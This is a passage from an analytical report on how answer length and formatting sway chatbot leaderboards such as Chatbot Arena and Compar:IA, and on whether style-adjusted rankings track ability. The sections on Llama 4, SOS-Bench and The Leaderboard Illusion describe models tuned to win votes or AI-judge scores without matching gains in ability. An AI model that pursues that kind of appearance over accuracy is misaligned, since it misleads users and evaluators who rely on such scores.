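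Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the short answers and partly to their rules for annotators, who had to justify every choice with specific content from the answers rather than vague praise such as "more thorough". The task may also matter, because a long speech can be a poor reply in a tense conversation. The study differs from Chatbot Arena in all of these ways, so it can't show which of them removed longer answers' advantage. It is still evidence against the idea that people prefer the longer of two answers regardless of the task or the judging instructions.

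## Whether adjusted rankings measure ability better

If padding and bold type inflate some models' scores, a ranking that corrects for them should agree better with tests with known answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) checked this using votes from Compar:IA, a website much like Chatbot Arena that the French government launched in October 2024. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.

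### The Compar:IA study

The study covers 137,293 French-language votes in which the user picked a winner, and ranks 116 models. The researchers rebuilt each pair of answers as they stood when the user voted, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards. They extended style control to cover emoji, code blocks, readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. About 127,000 votes had all the measurements.

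The table gives the change in the odds of winning when an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on a feature.

| Feature | Formatting features only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | +16.8% |

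These are modest effects. Between two equally strong models, 11% higher odds means a 52.6% chance of winning instead of 50%.

The estimate for bold is larger than the one for length here, whereas in the LMSYS analysis the coefficient for length was about 13 times the one for bold. The two sets of figures are not comparable, however, because LMSYS measured differences in length proportionally, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference. This choice appears to matter, since in their data one standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones.

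The results also depend on which features are included. One of the French measures, the ratio of distinct words to total words, falls as an answer gets longer, so it accounts for part of the association between length and winning. When the researchers used only length and the formatting features, length had the largest coefficient, as it did for LMSYS.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

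### Agreement with tests of ability

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw ranking and two adjusted ones with seven tests that do not depend on votes. The main one was the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. They included a model only if the same version appeared in both the rankings and the test, which left 38 models for the index and between 10 and 32 for the other tests. The last three columns give rank correlations.

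| Test | Models | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
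| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests. But every 95% interval for the change includes zero (the FrontierMath interval ends at exactly zero), so the data do not establish a difference in either direction. The agreement across tests is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because all the comparisons use the same Compar:IA rankings and many of the same models.

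The correction is unlikely to have produced a large improvement, since the interval for the 38 models in the index runs from a fall of 0.079 to a rise of 0.054. The full adjustment looks worse, with an interval from a fall of 0.199 to a rise of 0.005.

This comparison leaves out several models whose ranks changed a lot, including GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which had no matching scores in the index. Compar:IA's live leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting by default, and on 27 July 2026 the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The new order may look more believable, but only to someone who already expected GPT-5.3 to be better.

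Two of the live examples did have scores on the index. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 140. But Flash ranked fifth and Pro 15th before the adjustment, and Flash ranked 12th and Pro 27th after it.

Even a clear fall in correlation would not prove that formatting makes answers better. On Compar:IA, models with higher raw scores tend to use more formatting. If the most capable models also format heavily, formatting helps predict ability even when it doesn't help the reader, so removing its influence makes the ranking a worse predictor. The tests also lean toward science, mathematics and programming, while people ask chatbots for many other things.

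Adjusting for formatting slightly raised Compar:IA's agreement with four versions of the Chatbot Arena ranking, although the intervals for these increases also include zero. Closer agreement with other people's votes is not evidence that a ranking measures ability better, and the same is true of AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and running experiments that vary only the formatting of answers.

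### SOS-Bench and the preferences of AI judges

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI judges' preferences track ability. They built SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests with known answers, 152,380 items in all, and grouped the tests into world knowledge (including mathematics and programming), instruction following and safety. To measure preferences, they used Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult Chatbot Arena requests with a baseline model's answers.

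They scored three small models before and after training on preferences. The table names each model by the data used in its earlier training.

| Model | AI judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

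The score the judge gave the Magpie model more than doubled, while the model's knowledge score fell. Safety improved by five points, so the training did some good, but far less than one would expect from the judge's score.

Feuer and colleagues concluded that AI judges' preferences "do not correlate" with knowledge, safety and instruction following. But in their own comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard's AI-judged scores had correlations of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Chatbot Arena's human votes had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. With only eight models, all four figures are very uncertain. The training results better support the narrower conclusion that a judge's score can rise a great deal without a matching rise in ability.

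The researchers also altered the Magpie model's answers and had an AI judge score them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible, with an instruction to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The judge may have missed some of the errors, so the small penalty for them doesn't prove that it gives accuracy little weight. Either way, the wrong answers kept most of their score, and leaderboards rank models by score.

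All these scores are raw, so the study leaves open whether a correction for style would have made them track ability better.

### Distortion, quality or taste

People can accept all these figures and still disagree about whether to correct for style.

Some people regard the influence of style as a distortion to remove. Surge AI argues that Chatbot Arena's voters skim the answers and pick whichever looks more impressive. In one vote it examined, the winning answer stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which actually has nearly twice the area. The losing answer correctly explained the difference. If voters reward looks over accuracy, the ranking misleads its readers and encourages developers to work on how answers look.

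Surge sells data and evaluation products, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Surge reports that it disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. Two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree about half the time, so at face value this would make the votes worthless. That is hard to reconcile with the positive correlations between vote-based rankings and tests of ability. Wu and Aji, who had no such product to sell, found that crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short, correct ones.

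Style control might not have changed the outcome in the cake pan example, because it adjusts for length and formatting in the same way whether an answer is right or wrong. If the two answers about the pan had the same length and formatting, the wrong one would keep its full credit for winning. The example supports checking facts more than it supports style control.

Others hold that clear structure and completeness are part of a good answer, and that style control therefore penalises models for writing clearly. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a fuller answer can save the user a second question. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned. On Compar:IA, the link between formatting and winning varied with the type of request. Code blocks were associated with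 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. Bold helped in explanations but had no clear advantage in translations. The researchers sorted requests by keyword, which is a rough method, but the pattern is consistent with people liking formatting where it is useful.

However, headings draw attention to false claims as well as true ones, and a developer can add them without improving anything else. Bold text was also associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely on appearance when they have little else to judge by. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

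Compar:IA claims only that its ranking measures preference, not accuracy or technical ability. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers needs to know which one people like using, and it can look up accuracy elsewhere. On this reading, the raw ranking needs no correction as long as it is labelled as a measure of preference. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) are less charitable in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they describe such leaderboards as measuring how persuasive answers are to typical users.

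But a ranking based on preferences is useful only to people who share them. In *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), Gârbacea, Wang and Tan used votes released in 2023 to calculate a separate ranking for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings.

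Much of this disagreement could be noise. Each user made an average of 59 different requests, spread over as many as 20 models, which leaves only about six votes per model. Rankings from so few votes would differ widely even if everyone had the same taste. The answer also depends heavily on the method, since the same votes gave both 0.04 and 0.43.

Gârbacea and colleagues did find some sign of real differences between users. In a check on 18 users, the topics and writing style of a user's requests helped predict that user's ratings of the models. The overall ranking may therefore suit some people badly, but the study can't show how many.

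### Llama 4 and selective testing

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for human preference reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, as Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. Surge describes it as answering "what time is it?" with bold type, emoji and a bulleted list of options. Meta released a different version to the public. That version ranked 32nd on Chatbot Arena, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

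The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the customised version fell only from second to fifth when readers switched on style control. Length and markdown therefore seem to explain only a small part of its success. Users may have liked its tone, its content or some other feature that style control does not adjust for.

Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models the group tracked at the time. The released version may therefore have been more capable than its 32nd place in Chatbot Arena suggested, although the two lists contain different models and their ranks are not directly comparable. Without a similar score for the customised version, it is unclear whether Meta's tuning changed the model's ability as well as its appeal.

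Meta also had many candidates to choose from. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release. They traced the models mainly by asking each one who had made it, an imperfect method. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competing developer, and the paper discloses that some of the researchers had submitted models to the site.

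Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best can raise its score in two ways. Each score contains some luck, so the highest of many is probably a lucky one. Users may also really prefer some versions to others.

Singh and colleagues showed the role of luck by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

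LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. The more important disagreement is about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested gains of 50 points or more. LMArena objected that this figure depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen themselves. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise an even chance of winning to 51.6%. It also said the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

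LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test several versions, subject to capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected another 2,000 votes.

New votes would remove the luck from a published score, but a version that users really do prefer, for example because it uses more bold type, would keep its advantage. Private testing could therefore help a developer find a style that wins. Singh and colleagues counted Meta's private models but didn't compare their styles, so their paper isn't evidence that this happened. Style control doesn't remove the luck.

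Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on data from Chatbot Arena improves a model in general or only on the leaderboard. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data taken from the site. On Arena-Hard, the copies' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

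LMArena replied that Arena-Hard relies on an AI judge and a fixed set of requests, so the experiment does not show that the same training would win human votes. The experiment does show, much as Feuer and colleagues found, that a model can score much higher with an AI judge without gaining knowledge. The win rates don't show whether the copies learned a more appealing style or just benefited from training on similar requests. The second explanation is plausible because 7.3% of the requests Cohere's models received through the site in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.
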